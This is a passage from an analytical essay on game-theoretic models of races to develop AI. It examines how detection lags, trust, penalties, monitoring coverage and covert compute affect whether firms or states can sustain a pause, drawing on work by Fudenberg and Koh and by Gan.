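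In the stationary example κ₀ is β and Λ is λ + β, so the condition holds. With the paper's values, ω_cap is about 18.3. If the time unit were a year, the limit on expected overshoot would apply only when the average lag was under about 20 days, even though lags of up to 15 years would be short enough to make stopping first worthwhile. An average lag of a day would limit the expected overshoot to about 15 days, and a lag of a week to about five months. With an average lag of a month, the theorem gives no limit. These are worst-case figures, and the proof makes several generous approximations, so the real overshoot might be far smaller. But they show that guaranteeing a short race can require much faster detection than making it worthwhile to stop first.

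The score contest with a rising hazard fails the tail condition because its hazard grows without limit and Λ is infinite. The firms might well still stop soon after the ceiling, since a higher hazard also makes racing less attractive, but this theorem does not prove that they would.

### What a first stopper gains by being seen

In the stop value, ω is the rate at which the rival learns that the first firm has stopped. It does not depend on how quickly the first firm can observe its rival. A firm considering whether to stop first therefore gains by making itself easier to watch, even if its rival does not do the same. With the paper's values, cutting the average lag from 15 to 1 raises the stop value from 1.18 to 4.68, and cutting the lag to 0.1 raises it to 8.90. A firm could reasonably spend a good deal on inspectors to achieve that increase.

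Fudenberg and Koh assume the same news rate for both firms. If the rates differ, only one firm's stop has to be seen quickly enough for the argument for racing forever to fail, because that firm would then gain by stopping.

A difference in openness could settle who stops first. Suppose news of the open side's stop takes 0.1 time units to arrive on average, news of the secretive side's stop takes 5, and the other values are as in the paper. The open side gets 8.90 by stopping first. It would get only 3.75 by waiting for its rival to stop first, even if the rival stopped today, because it would probably keep racing for a long time before finding out. The secretive side gets 9.53 by following and 1.94 by stopping first. The two sides therefore agree that the open side should stop first, and the war of attrition disappears. With the secretive side's delay still at 5, the open side prefers to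 stop first whenever its own delay is below about 1.5.

This assumes that both sides are rational and that news of a stop always arrives eventually. If the rival might be a type that never stops, or if some stops would never be confirmed, being open is worth less.

Announcing a stop would not be enough to gain these benefits, because a firm that was still racing could make the same announcement, and would want to if its rival would believe it. The first firm to stop has to let its rival see something that would not happen if the firm were still developing AI. If rivals don't believe Anthropic about its six-week pretraining delay, for example, the company loses six weeks without changing what they do.

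The first firm to stop doesn't have to reveal how advanced its technology is. At or beyond the ceiling, a rival that learns of the stop wants to stop too, regardless of exactly when the first firm stopped, so the first firm only has to show that it has ended development. Before the ceiling, the date matters more because it determines how far the first firm has fallen behind, and so how much its rival could gain by continuing.

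Inspectors would have good reason to keep information about whether a company has stopped separate from information about its capabilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which models races under different assumptions about what rivals know of each other, finds that revealing capabilities can lower the risk of disaster, because a side that learns it is far behind may give up, but can raise the risk in other cases. An inspection that confirmed a halt without disclosing test results or model designs would give the first side to stop most of what it needs while avoiding much of this danger. It would also be easier for a company to accept, since the company would not be handing its methods to a competitor that was still racing.

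## Why faster detection can hurt when the rival may never stop

The analysis so far assumes that each side is certain its rival would stop once it learned that the other had. No real government could be certain of this, because the rival's leaders may think the danger is imaginary, or may accept any risk rather than come second, and would then keep racing whatever they learned. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in the later part of *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm in their model is either rational or a type that never stops, and it doesn't know which type its rival is. They call the second type "crazy", after a 1982 model by Kreps and Wilson, but such a firm might simply disagree about the danger.

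Trust, ℓ, is the odds that the rival is rational. If the probability that it is rational is p, then ℓ = p/(1 − p), so odds of 1 mean a probability of 50 percent and odds of 0.09 mean about 8 percent. This section again uses the stationary example, in which a rational side wants to stop as soon as it knows that its rival has stopped. With the paper's values, racing forever is worth 1.18, a safe future with both sides stopped is worth 10, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74.

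### Stopping first and stopping on an agreed date

A side that stops first hopes that its rival is rational and will follow once it learns of the stop. With an agreed date, both sides are supposed to stop at the same moment, and neither can see then whether the other has.

Let V₀ be the value of stopping beside a rival that never stops. A side that stops first gets the stop value V_S if its rival is rational and V₀ if it isn't. This beats the race value V_R if p × V_S + (1 − p) × V₀ is at least V_R, which means that trust must be at least

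ℓ_first = (V_R − V₀) / (V_S − V_R).

The numerator is what the side loses by stopping first if its rival doesn't follow, which is 0.44 with the paper's values. The denominator is what the side gains if a rational rival does follow. When news is slower than ω̄, the side has nothing to gain, so no amount of trust in the rival makes stopping first worthwhile.

A side that stops on an agreed date gets 1/r if the rival is rational and V₀ if it isn't. But it could also let the date pass, keep racing, and stop only when it has proof that the rival stopped. It would then get V_W from a rational rival, which is less than 1/r because it stopped late, and V_R from one that never stops. Waiting for confirmation is a kind of insurance. A side that was certain of its rival would have no use for it, but a side with doubts will stop on the date only if trust is at least

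ℓ_agreed = (V_R − V₀) / (1/r − V_W).

Here the denominator is the loss from being late, (λ − α) / (r × (ω + r + λ − α)), which shrinks as news arrives faster. A side that waits for proof loses 6.25 of the 10 it would have had with a rational rival when the average lag is 5 time units, but only 1.92 when the lag is 0.5.

### The opposite effects of faster news

Faster detection therefore lowers the trust needed to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner, but it raises the trust needed for an agreed stop, because each side loses less by waiting for proof. The table uses the paper's values.

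| Average lag | Odds needed to stop first | Odds needed for an agreed stop | Possible outcomes at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No odds are enough | 0.074 | Agreed stop or endless race |
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.074 | Agreed stop or endless race |
| 2.5 | 0.259 | 0.087 | Agreed stop or endless race |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.096 | Endless race only |
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.139 | Endless race only |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.227 | One side can stop first |
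| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.924 | One side can stop first |
| Instant | 0.049 | No odds are enough | One side can stop first |

At the trust odds of 0.09 that Fudenberg and Koh single out, the agreed stop holds only if the loss from being late is at least 0.44/0.09, or about 4.84. The loss falls below that once ω passes about 0.43, an average lag of 2.3. The gain from stopping first over racing must also reach 4.84, and it does so only when ω is above about 1.79, an average lag below 0.56. When ω is between 0.43 and 1.79, every equilibrium is an endless race. If the time unit were a year, cutting the average lag from 30 months to 12 would make the agreed stop impossible, and stopping first would become possible only once the lag fell below seven months.

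If trust is below both thresholds, no rational side ever stops first, whatever its plan. A rational rival can help a side that stops now in only two ways, by having stopped already or by following later. The case for stopping is strongest if the rival stopped at the same moment, when waiting does the most harm, or if the rival will keep going until it sees proof that the other side has stopped, when only a first stop can end the race. With trust below both thresholds, waiting is better even in these two cases.

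When news is so slow that ω is below β (an average lag of more than 4 here), the trust needed for an agreed stop stays at 0.074. The best way to cheat is then to stop slightly late without waiting for proof, and the speed of news doesn't affect that.

### The three trust zones

In the low zone, where trust is below both thresholds, nobody stops and disaster is certain. In the medium zone, trust is high enough for an agreed stop but too low for stopping first. An immediate joint stop and an endless race are then both equilibria. The high zone begins at ℓ_first. There the endless race is no longer an equilibrium, and the probability that two rational sides race forever is at most

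(ℓ_first / ℓ)².

The square arises because the race lasts forever only if both sides hold out. If one rational side is very likely to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, the rival does well to stop first, because the waiting side will follow once it has that proof. If either side's chance of never making the first move were above ℓ_first/ℓ, the other would be sure to stop eventually. Both can therefore race forever only if each chance is at most ℓ_first/ℓ, and since the two are independent, the probability that both hold out is at most (ℓ_first/ℓ)².

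Doubling the trust odds cuts this limit to a quarter, but just inside the zone the limit is still high. At trust odds of 0.09 and an average lag of 0.5, the probability that two rational sides race forever could be as high as 90 percent. Instant detection at the same odds would lower the limit only to 30 percent. At even odds and an average lag of 1, the limit is about 1.5 percent.

The medium zone disappears once ω passes about 0.91, where the two thresholds cross at odds of 0.13. If news arrives faster than that, a side may trust its rival enough to stop first but not enough to stop on an agreed date. One side then has to stop while the other waits for proof, and they need to agree beforehand which side will stop first.

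### How much trust counts as intermediate

At odds of 0.09, each side has an 8 percent chance of being rational, so the chance that both are is 0.7 percent. In all other cases at least one side never stops, and disaster is certain whatever the other does. The agreed stop that faster detection prevents would therefore have averted disaster less than 1 percent of the time. In the model, that stop is worth attempting only because disaster is certain without it.

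The effect can also appear at more ordinary levels of trust, though this is a calculation from the paper's formulas, not a result it reports. With the other set of values used for the detection threshold (r at 0.3 and λ at 0.6, with α and β unchanged) and odds of 1.5, meaning a 60 percent chance that the rival is rational, the agreed stop fails once ω passes about 0.35. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 0.95. Both sides are rational 36 percent of the time, so much more is lost when ω is between those two values. More trust is needed here mainly because λ is only slightly greater than α. A side therefore loses little by racing on for a while beside a stopped rival, and is tempted to check first.

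Under the paper's values, the gap exists only if each side puts the probability that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. Under the other set of values, the range is about 57 to 70 percent. Below the range, an agreed stop never works, and above it, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed stop fails. So faster detection does harm only in a fairly narrow range, but where that range lies depends on rates that nobody has measured for AI.

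### Penalties for waiting

*Racing to Ruin* has no penalties, but they are easy to add. Suppose a side that races past the agreed date pays a penalty with a present value of F. The penalty's effect depends greatly on who collects it.

If a side owes the penalty F only when its rival kept the agreement, F adds to the loss from being late. At odds of 0.09 and an average lag of 1, an F of at least 1.72, about 17 percent of the value of a safe future, restores the agreed stop. If an outside authority fines any side that is still racing, whatever its rival did, F need only be about 0.14. The conditional penalty must be much larger because a side with this little trust expects its rival to cheat, and so expects to owe the penalty only rarely. Even with instant detection, an unconditional fine of about 0.40 would be enough.

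A government could impose such a fine on two companies under its jurisdiction. The United States and China have no authority above them, and trade sanctions they impose on each other are closer to the conditional kind. Either penalty requires evidence of when a side stopped, and in the model, news of a stop doesn't show when it happened. A side that stopped two months late could claim it had stopped on time and the monitors were slow.

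Inspectors could also help by visiting both sides but releasing all their findings on one preset day. A side that waited for proof could then never benefit from an early report. At odds of 0.09 and with the paper's values, the agreed stop would hold with a fixed delay of about 1.45, whereas reports arriving at random times would need an average delay of at least 2.3. But a fixed delay is worse for a side that means to stop first, so monitors would have to know which kind of pause they were monitoring.

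### Small steps

Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, interpreted the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 468* as showing that avoiding disaster depends on firms' ability to trust each other. In the model, though, each side starts with a given level of trust and can earn more only by stopping for good. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarts to later work, so the following discussion of pauses in small steps is inference that draws on some older work on arms races.

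In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States reduce Cold War tension through unilateral concessions. It would announce each one in advance, invite the Soviet Union to reciprocate, and go further if the Soviets did. Each concession would be small enough not to leave the United States exposed if they didn't.

The stationary example gives some support to this. A side that pauses for a moment gives up α × V_R in progress, and gains a chance p × ω, per unit of time, that a rational rival will notice and follow. If it can resume later, a short pause pays whenever

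p × ω ≥ ω̄.

At odds of 0.09, the ability to resume lowers the required ω from 1.79 to about 0.81, because the side doesn't have to stay stopped beside a rival that never stops. It can pause, grow more doubtful as the silence continues, and give up on the pause. With ω at 2, it would wait about 0.48 time units, roughly one average lag.

This best case assumes that the side that paused sees the reply at once and that neither side restarts after both have stopped. (In this example neither would want to, since λ is greater than α.) In practice, the rival would have to detect the pause and the first side would have to detect the rival's stop before giving up, whereas a permanent stop only has to be detected by the rival. The rival might also learn of the pause after it had ended, and would then stop while the first side was racing again. This calculation also leaves out how being able to restart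 would change the agreed stop, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

Small steps are also easy to fake. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a gesture reassures when an untrustworthy side would lose too much by imitating it. A developer that never meant to stop could halt a training run for a week, let its rival stop, and then resume the run. It would find it much harder to abandon a half-built data centre. A series of steps would probably have to start small, to limit the loss if the rival doesn't reciprocate, but soon require larger sacrifices, or it would do little to raise trust.

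*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* comes closer to a stepwise pause because firms can adjust their speeds. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, one firm has a small lead and is level with the safety threshold. It slows to the speed at which safety advances and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then races on and the leader resumes racing too, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, which is 1.5 percent lower than the 0.3448 it would have received if it had never slowed down. If the rival instead slows down once it catches up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. Both firms in the paper are rational, but if the leader were unsure whether its rival would also slow down, slowing down would be worthwhile if the probability of that were above about 17 percent.

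Fudenberg and Koh also find something like Osgood's exchange of concessions among rational firms. If one firm pauses, the other controls how far the technology gets ahead of safety, and it has its own reason to avoid disaster. The rival's self-interest therefore protects the firm that paused, which can count on a better payoff than it would get from racing. That makes it safer for the other firm to pause at an earlier stage, and the same reasoning repeats at each stage back to the start. It would fail if the rival never stopped, because the firm that paused would not have that protection.

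Restraint in that paper also depends on a threat, like the one in the RAND model, to race forever if either side departs from the plan. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft on technological competition between great powers, relies on a similar threat. In its model, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries, and the bargain can hold because the laggard could resume racing if the leader broke it. Such a threat restrains a rational rival but has no effect on one that never stops. It also conflicts with Kydd's advice, since a side that dismantles its data centres to prove its sincerity gives up the means to carry out the threat.

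## How long a secret violation can go unseen before a pause fails

A threat to resume racing deters a rational rival only if the rival expects the other side to discover a violation in time. A side that announces a pause but secretly continues may be well ahead by the time anyone finds out.

In their September 2026 paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh analyze this danger using a model in which two firms can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' maximum of 1. Both firms face a disaster hazard λ only while either is ahead of safety, so they can grow without risk by advancing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Pacing limits the firms' speed rather than halting them, and this affects the results.

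Each firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag, L, when it deploys its model. Profits and danger depend only on deployed models, so a secret model has no effect until its release. That assumption is reasonable if models are dangerous mainly in use, but not if the pause is meant to prevent accidents during training.

The firms start level with safety, and each paces as long as everything it has seen of the other is consistent with pacing. If it sees a departure, it races forever. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unobserved for L units of time, building a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival reacts. Both then develop at full speed, so the lead is permanent.

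The rival must also be willing to carry out its threat. Holding back one unit of capability would lower the logarithm of its profits by at least α and reduce its cumulative exposure to disaster by at most λ/(1 − g). It therefore prefers to race if λ is less than (1 − g)α, whatever it believes about progress it hasn't yet seen.

### The longest tolerable lag

As before, α is a firm's gain from its own progress, β its loss from its rival's, and r the discount rate. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. Three payoffs then determine whether the agreement can last, each expressed as a multiple of current profits:

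- **Pacing.** Profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard, so pacing is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- **A violation seen at once.** Both firms race, and the violator gets 1/b, where b = r − α + β + λ.
- **A violation never seen.** The rival keeps pacing while the violator races, and the violator gets 1/a, where a = r − α + βg + λ.

With a lag of L, the violator gets

1/a − (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−aL),

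which rises from 1/b towards 1/a as the lag grows. Setting this equal to P gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

L* = (1/a) × ln[(1/a − 1/b) / (1/a − P)].

The table uses values from one of the paper's illustrations: α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh do not report these lags, which were calculated from their formula with a constant hazard.

| Hazard λ | Violation seen at once | Violation never seen | Pacing | Longest tolerable lag |
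|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.400 | No lag works |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.400 | No limit |

When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, a firm gains by racing even if its rival sees it immediately, so better monitoring can't make the agreement hold. Between 0.5 and 1, pacing can last if the detection lag is no longer than L*. When the hazard is at least (1 − g)α = 1, a firm doesn't gain from a violation even if its rival never finds out, because the added danger to the violator outweighs the extra growth, so each firm can pace without threatening the other.

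If one unit of time is ten years, these firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. The pause then holds with a detection lag of up to about two years if the hazard is 7 percent a year, and up to about six years if it is 9 percent. At 5 percent the pause fails however short the lag is, and at 10 percent it holds with any lag. These numbers are illustrative, but in this example a fairly small disagreement about the danger matters more than a large improvement in monitoring.

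Faster safety research lengthens the tolerable lag, because firms can grow faster while pacing and so gain less by racing. At a hazard of 0.7, raising the pacing growth rate g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the lag from 0.20 to 0.55. The tolerable lag is also longer when firms are more patient. With g at 0.5, lowering their discount rate r from 3 to 2 lengthens it from 0.20 to 0.32.

As with a first stop, random detection works better than a fixed delay because some violations are discovered early. At a hazard of 0.9, the same payoffs would allow an average lag of about 1.4 if detection occurred at a constant rate, compared with 0.61 for a fixed delay.

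A full halt is harder to sustain than pacing because firms would give up nearly all their growth. If g is close to zero, the two cutoffs in the example rise from 0.5 and 1 to about 1 and 2. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing tolerates a lag of 0.61, but the halt would fail however short the lag. Inspectors may find a halt easier to check, though, since any large training run would break it. To enforce a speed limit, they would have to judge how fast a permitted project was advancing.

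In this version of the model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag or hazard. If one firm races, its technology keeps the danger going, so the other would lose profits by slowing down without making anyone safer. Monitoring can therefore protect an agreement to pace, but it is not enough to bring one about. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example through embedded evaluators, which would shorten the lag L.

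### If a secret winner ends the game

In this model, a violator's lead raises its profits, but the rival can always race in response. The threat of that race would not deter a violator that could win outright before the rival reacted. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, makes this possibility its main argument against a pause. It assumes that at some level of capability an advantage becomes self-reinforcing, so that everyone else gives up competing. A state that secretly reached that level would have no reason to fear a renewed race.

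The essay contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A state does not win just by having a bomb, and if it uses one, its enemies know within minutes and can retaliate. But a state could reach the threshold of superintelligence in secret, and reaching it may itself be decisive. The essay also argues that a dangerous research program can look exactly like safety research or ordinary narrow AI work until it crosses the threshold, so monitors could never be confident that a rival was complying.

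The essay concludes from this that states should not pause, using a rule called minimax regret. Under this rule, a state picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. The worst regret from pausing is that a rival secretly wins and keeps its advantage for good. The worst regret from breaking the pause, according to the essay, is a limited penalty such as sanctions or military strikes.

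This leaves out the possibility that a violator's own AI system could destroy the violator. A commenter on the essay points out that the AI might win, rather than any country. Suppose a controlled win is worth 100, the status quo 10, losing to a rival 0, and a disaster −100. A state that pauses while its rival wins safely has a regret of up to 100. A state that breaks an otherwise sound pause and causes a disaster has a regret of 110. With these invented numbers, pausing is the better choice under the same rule.

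The essay replies that considering alignment risk makes the problem harder, because outsiders cannot tell whether a rival is using its computing power to make AI safe or to cheat. It also raises the concern that the states most likely to cheat would be the most reckless. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on fear of disaster, because a reckless state might be confident that it could control the system.

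Cooperation can survive in a repeated game that is certain to end, as in the RAND model described earlier, if the players think the game will probably last long enough for a punishment to matter. The essay is therefore less convincing when it claims that cooperation requires a positive probability that the game never ends.

The essay adds that a player can choose to end this game, whereas a random ending affects all players equally. The distinction is fair, but a player cannot win instantly. It has to advance from the paused level of capability to the decisive one, and its rival may notice before it gets there.

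Fudenberg and Koh's model can represent a decisive lead with one extra assumption, that a lead of size W would end the contest. A violator's lead grows at a rate of 1 − g until its rival reacts, so for the pause to hold, the lag must be shorter than W/(1 − g) and no longer than L*. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a lag of 0.61 gives the violator a lead of about 0.30. If a lead of 0.2 were decisive, the lag would have to be below 0.4. A decisive prize could also overturn the result that a pause holds at any lag when risk is high, because the violator might accept the danger for a chance to win.

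### The time a violator needs

A rival needs time to respond after it detects a violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader keeps its lead only if

D + ℓ < T,

where D is the detection lag, ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart, and T is the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's frozen technology. If the pause is due to end before the leader can respond, the time until then replaces D + ℓ.

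The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning slows as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to make up its six-month lag. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months. A rival that depends on copying therefore leaves more time to respond than one with the same lag and a stronger research program.

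The time a secret violation can go unseen before the pause fails gets shorter as the pause goes on, even while both sides comply. Gan assumes that each side's stock of compute keeps growing, doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and needs less time to close the same gap. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.

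Gan then asks how much monitoring is needed to deter the follower from cheating. In the example, a side gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both end up racing. If p is the chance of discovery in time, a violator expects 3.2 − 2.2p, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once p reaches about 32 percent. At the start of the pause, monitors could deter the follower even if they took 31 months on average to find a violation.

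But that standard is enough only for a rival that has the same payoffs and makes the same calculation. If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. To hold its chance of success to 10 percent, monitors would need to detect cheating within about five months on average at the start of the pause, and within two and a half months on average two years into the pause.

Both sides must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, neither would pay for an average detection time shorter than 18 months. An 18-month average would deter the follower as long as it needed at least 6.9 months to catch up, which holds until month 18.9 of the pause. Deterrence would end in month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart, and in month 10.9 if it needed two. In this example, each month of restart time shortens the pause by about four months. Halving the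 monitoring cost would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. All these payoffs and costs are illustrative.

A side can credibly threaten to restart only if it would rather race than stay paused while its rival advances. In Gan's example, the leader would restart if the risks were milder. If racing carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would stay paused, so the follower could ignore the threat. About six months of safety research during the pause would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms don't need the threat when the risk is high, because the danger itself discourages cheating. But in Gan's game, a side may accept the danger because it can win full strategic control if it is the only one to cheat.

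In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The violation would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, perhaps militarily, before losing it.

When two rivals start level, any secret progress puts the violator ahead, so the key question is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Gan measures that lead in months of normal, full-speed development. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can never hold at the assumed monitoring cost. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it is 18 months, until month 22.8.

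### Doing it with fewer chips

These figures assume that a violator can use as much compute as an open program, which is unlikely if inspectors are watching its main data centres. A smaller project would take longer, and Gan's equations can be used to calculate how much longer. The table assumes that a decisive lead takes 12 months of normal development, that the project learns nothing from others, and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's calibration. The results for smaller and fixed compute stocks are calculated from the equations and do not appear in the paper.

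| Secret project's compute, as a share of an open program's at the start of the pause | Months needed if it starts at once and its stock doubles every six months | Months needed if it starts after two years and its stock has kept doubling | Months needed if its stock never grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 3.9 | 17 |
| 25% | 19 | 7.0 | 35 |
| 10% | 25 | 10 | 55 |
| 1% | 42 | 22 | 173 |

A project with 1 percent of the compute and no new chips would need more than 14 years. If its chip stock doubled every six months, it would need three and a half years from the start of the pause, or less than two if it waited two years to begin. Keeping secret stocks from growing, for example by banning purchases, can therefore protect a long pause even if some chips are already hidden.

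The Plan A proposal relies on small projects being slow. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a way to delay superintelligence until 2040. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would make their research transparent. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the argument for the plan as a claim that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones.

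The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough at less than 10 percent in its scenario, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. Whether that chance is low enough to deter a state depends on how much the state values winning. With Gan's values of 2.5 for mutual compliance and 1 for a renewed race, a state with a 10 percent chance of success would gain from cheating only if it valued winning at more than 16, over six times the value of mutual compliance. A state that expects the winner to dominate the world permanently might well value winning that highly.

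The agreement would slow the United States, which would benefit China whether it complied or ran a secret project. A commenter on the proposal cites this benefit to argue that China would gain from signing and cheating, whatever the secret project achieved. But China has a reason to cheat only if the project adds more than China would lose if the United States discovered it and resumed racing.

Better algorithms might let a small project move faster than these figures suggest. In the discussion of *additional research for plan a*, a commenter cites a median estimate that a secret project might have compute equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The commenter reckons that much compute could simulate at least 1.5 million human brains, if anyone knew how. Another participant notes that the estimate doesn't account for the chance of detection, and that algorithms can spread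 to a covert project more easily than compute can.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that the decisive threshold is a level of capability, not an amount of compute. If researchers found a way to reach it with far fewer chips, a violator could need much less time than its rival had planned for. Permitted safety research could produce such a method by accident, and a rule that all research be transparent would reveal it to the violator. Inspectors would then have to find violations faster even if the number of hidden chips stayed the same.

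## What partial coverage and false signals do to the predictions

A secret project on smuggled chips may be slow, but it may also never be detected. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, news always arrives unless disaster comes first, and the news is always true. Real monitors will miss some activity and misread some of what they see. The calculations below relax both assumptions using the papers' formulas, but they are extensions that neither paper reports.

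### When some stops are never confirmed

Suppose monitoring ever confirms a stop only with probability c, and that when it does, the news arrives at rate ω as before. The rival is rational with probability p. A side that stops first needs both things to go right, because a rational rival that never hears of the stop keeps racing, just like a rival that would never stop anyway. In either case the first side gets V₀, the value of stopping beside a rival that never stops. Its expected value is therefore

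V₀ + p × c × [ω / (ω + r + λ + β)] × (1/r − V₀).

The fraction in brackets allows for the danger, the impatience and the shrinking profits while the side waits for its rival to find out. It approaches 1 as news becomes instant. Stopping first beats racing forever if

p × c × ω / (ω + r + λ + β) ≥ q, where q = (V_R − V₀) / (1/r − V₀).

The numerator of q is what the first stopper loses if nobody follows, and the denominator is how much better off it would be if its rival followed at once. q is about 0.05 with the paper's values and about 0.27 with the second set used earlier (r = 0.3 and λ = 0.6).

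Since the fraction is always below 1, stopping first can't be worthwhile if p × c is below q, no matter how fast the news arrives. The table shows the longest tolerable average lag for a side that is certain its rival is rational.

| Coverage | Longest average lag, paper's values | Longest average lag, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.0 | 2.33 |
| 90% | 13.4 | 2.01 |
| 70% | 10.3 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
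| 30% | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.8 | No lag works |

The top row repeats the thresholds for ω̄ derived earlier. Halving the coverage cuts the tolerable lag by about half under the paper's values and by more than two-thirds under the second set. The drop is smaller under the paper's values for the same reason as before. Those values make racing forever so bad that even a small chance of ending the race is worth a good deal.

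Coverage and trust enter the condition only as a product, so a side that is sure of its rival but has 50 percent coverage is in the same position as one that has full coverage but gives its rival a 50 percent chance of being rational. If both are in doubt, the condition is harder to meet. Under the second set, a side that puts p at 60 percent needs at least 45 percent coverage even if news is instant. Under the paper's values, a side with the trust odds of 0.09 discussed earlier needs at least 57 percent.

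A side has more control over coverage than over trust, because it can open its buildings and records to inspectors but can't make its rival rational. But a suspicious rival may still think there are buildings it hasn't been shown, so full coverage of a stop is hard to reach even for a side that hides nothing.

Published detection times can also mislead, because they include only the cases that someone found. If inspectors find half of all violations and take two months on average to find each one, their records will show an average lag of two months but omit the violations they missed.

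### An agreed date needs less confirmation

Partial coverage has the opposite effect on a stop that both sides make on an agreed date. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, even if no one has confirmed it. Confirmation matters mainly to a side tempted to wait past the date for proof. If some stops are never confirmed, that side may keep racing long after its rival has stopped.

With instant news and the paper's values, the trust odds needed for an agreed stop are 0.074/(1 − c), where c is coverage. The odds needed are 0.15 at 50 percent coverage and 0.74 at 90 percent, and at full coverage no odds are enough, as before. Higher coverage also makes an agreed stop harder to sustain when news is slower. At odds of 0.09 and an average lag of 1, the stop fails under full coverage but holds when coverage is below about 65 percent.

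That is a weak reason to want bad monitors. In *Racing to Ruin*, nobody restarts, so a side that has stopped has nothing more to hide, and missed news does no harm once both sides have stopped. If the sides can resume in secret, bad monitors make cheating harder to detect.

### When some violations are never found

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a violator's gains come only from models in use. A missed violation would have to be a model that brings in profits without the rival noticing, perhaps because the company or an army uses it internally. Suppose this happens with probability 1 − c, and that otherwise the violation comes to light after the lag L. With a and b as defined for L*, the longest tolerable lag, racing for good is worth

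1/a − c × (1/a − 1/b) × e^(−aL).

Pacing can survive only if this is no more than P, the value of pacing. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the condition becomes

c × e^(−2.4L) ≥ 0.232.

Monitors would have to catch at least 23 percent of violations, even if they caught those immediately. At lower hazards, where a violator has less to fear from its own racing, they would have to catch a much larger share.

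| Hazard λ | Minimum coverage with no lag | Longest lag at 100% | At 90% | At 70% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.09 | 0.04 | None | None |
| 0.7 | 65% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | None |
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

If one unit of time is ten years and coverage is 50 percent, inspectors have a little over three years to find a violation at a hazard of 0.9, and about six months at a hazard of 0.8. Meeting these time limits is necessary but may not be sufficient, because they rule out only cheating by racing permanently. A violator that saw no reaction after the lag had passed would realise it had escaped notice, and might then do better by slowing down again before disaster struck.

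In Gan's game, monitors with 50 percent coverage could deter the follower at the start of the pause only if their average detection time was no more than about 12 months, instead of 31. Monitors with less than 90 percent coverage can't hold a determined cheat's chance of success to 10 percent, however quickly they detect cheating.

### The violator chooses where to cheat

So far c has been a fixed number, as though violations happened at random places, but a violator that knows where inspectors look will cheat somewhere else. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, when arms control prompted the first work on inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes these as games in which one side checks whether the other obeys a set of rules. The inspecting side tries to deter violations or, failing that, to detect them as surely and as early as possible,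 while the other side may want to break the rules without being caught. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) assumes that any illegal action will be planned strategically, and looks for an inspection scheme that makes complying the better choice.

Suppose a rival has two sites, one large and one small, and inspectors can visit only one of them in each period. A secret run is worth 10 to the rival at the large site and 4 at the small one, but nothing if inspectors find it.

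- If they always visit the large site, the rival cheats at the small one and gets 4.
- If they toss a coin, the rival cheats at the large site and expects to get 5.
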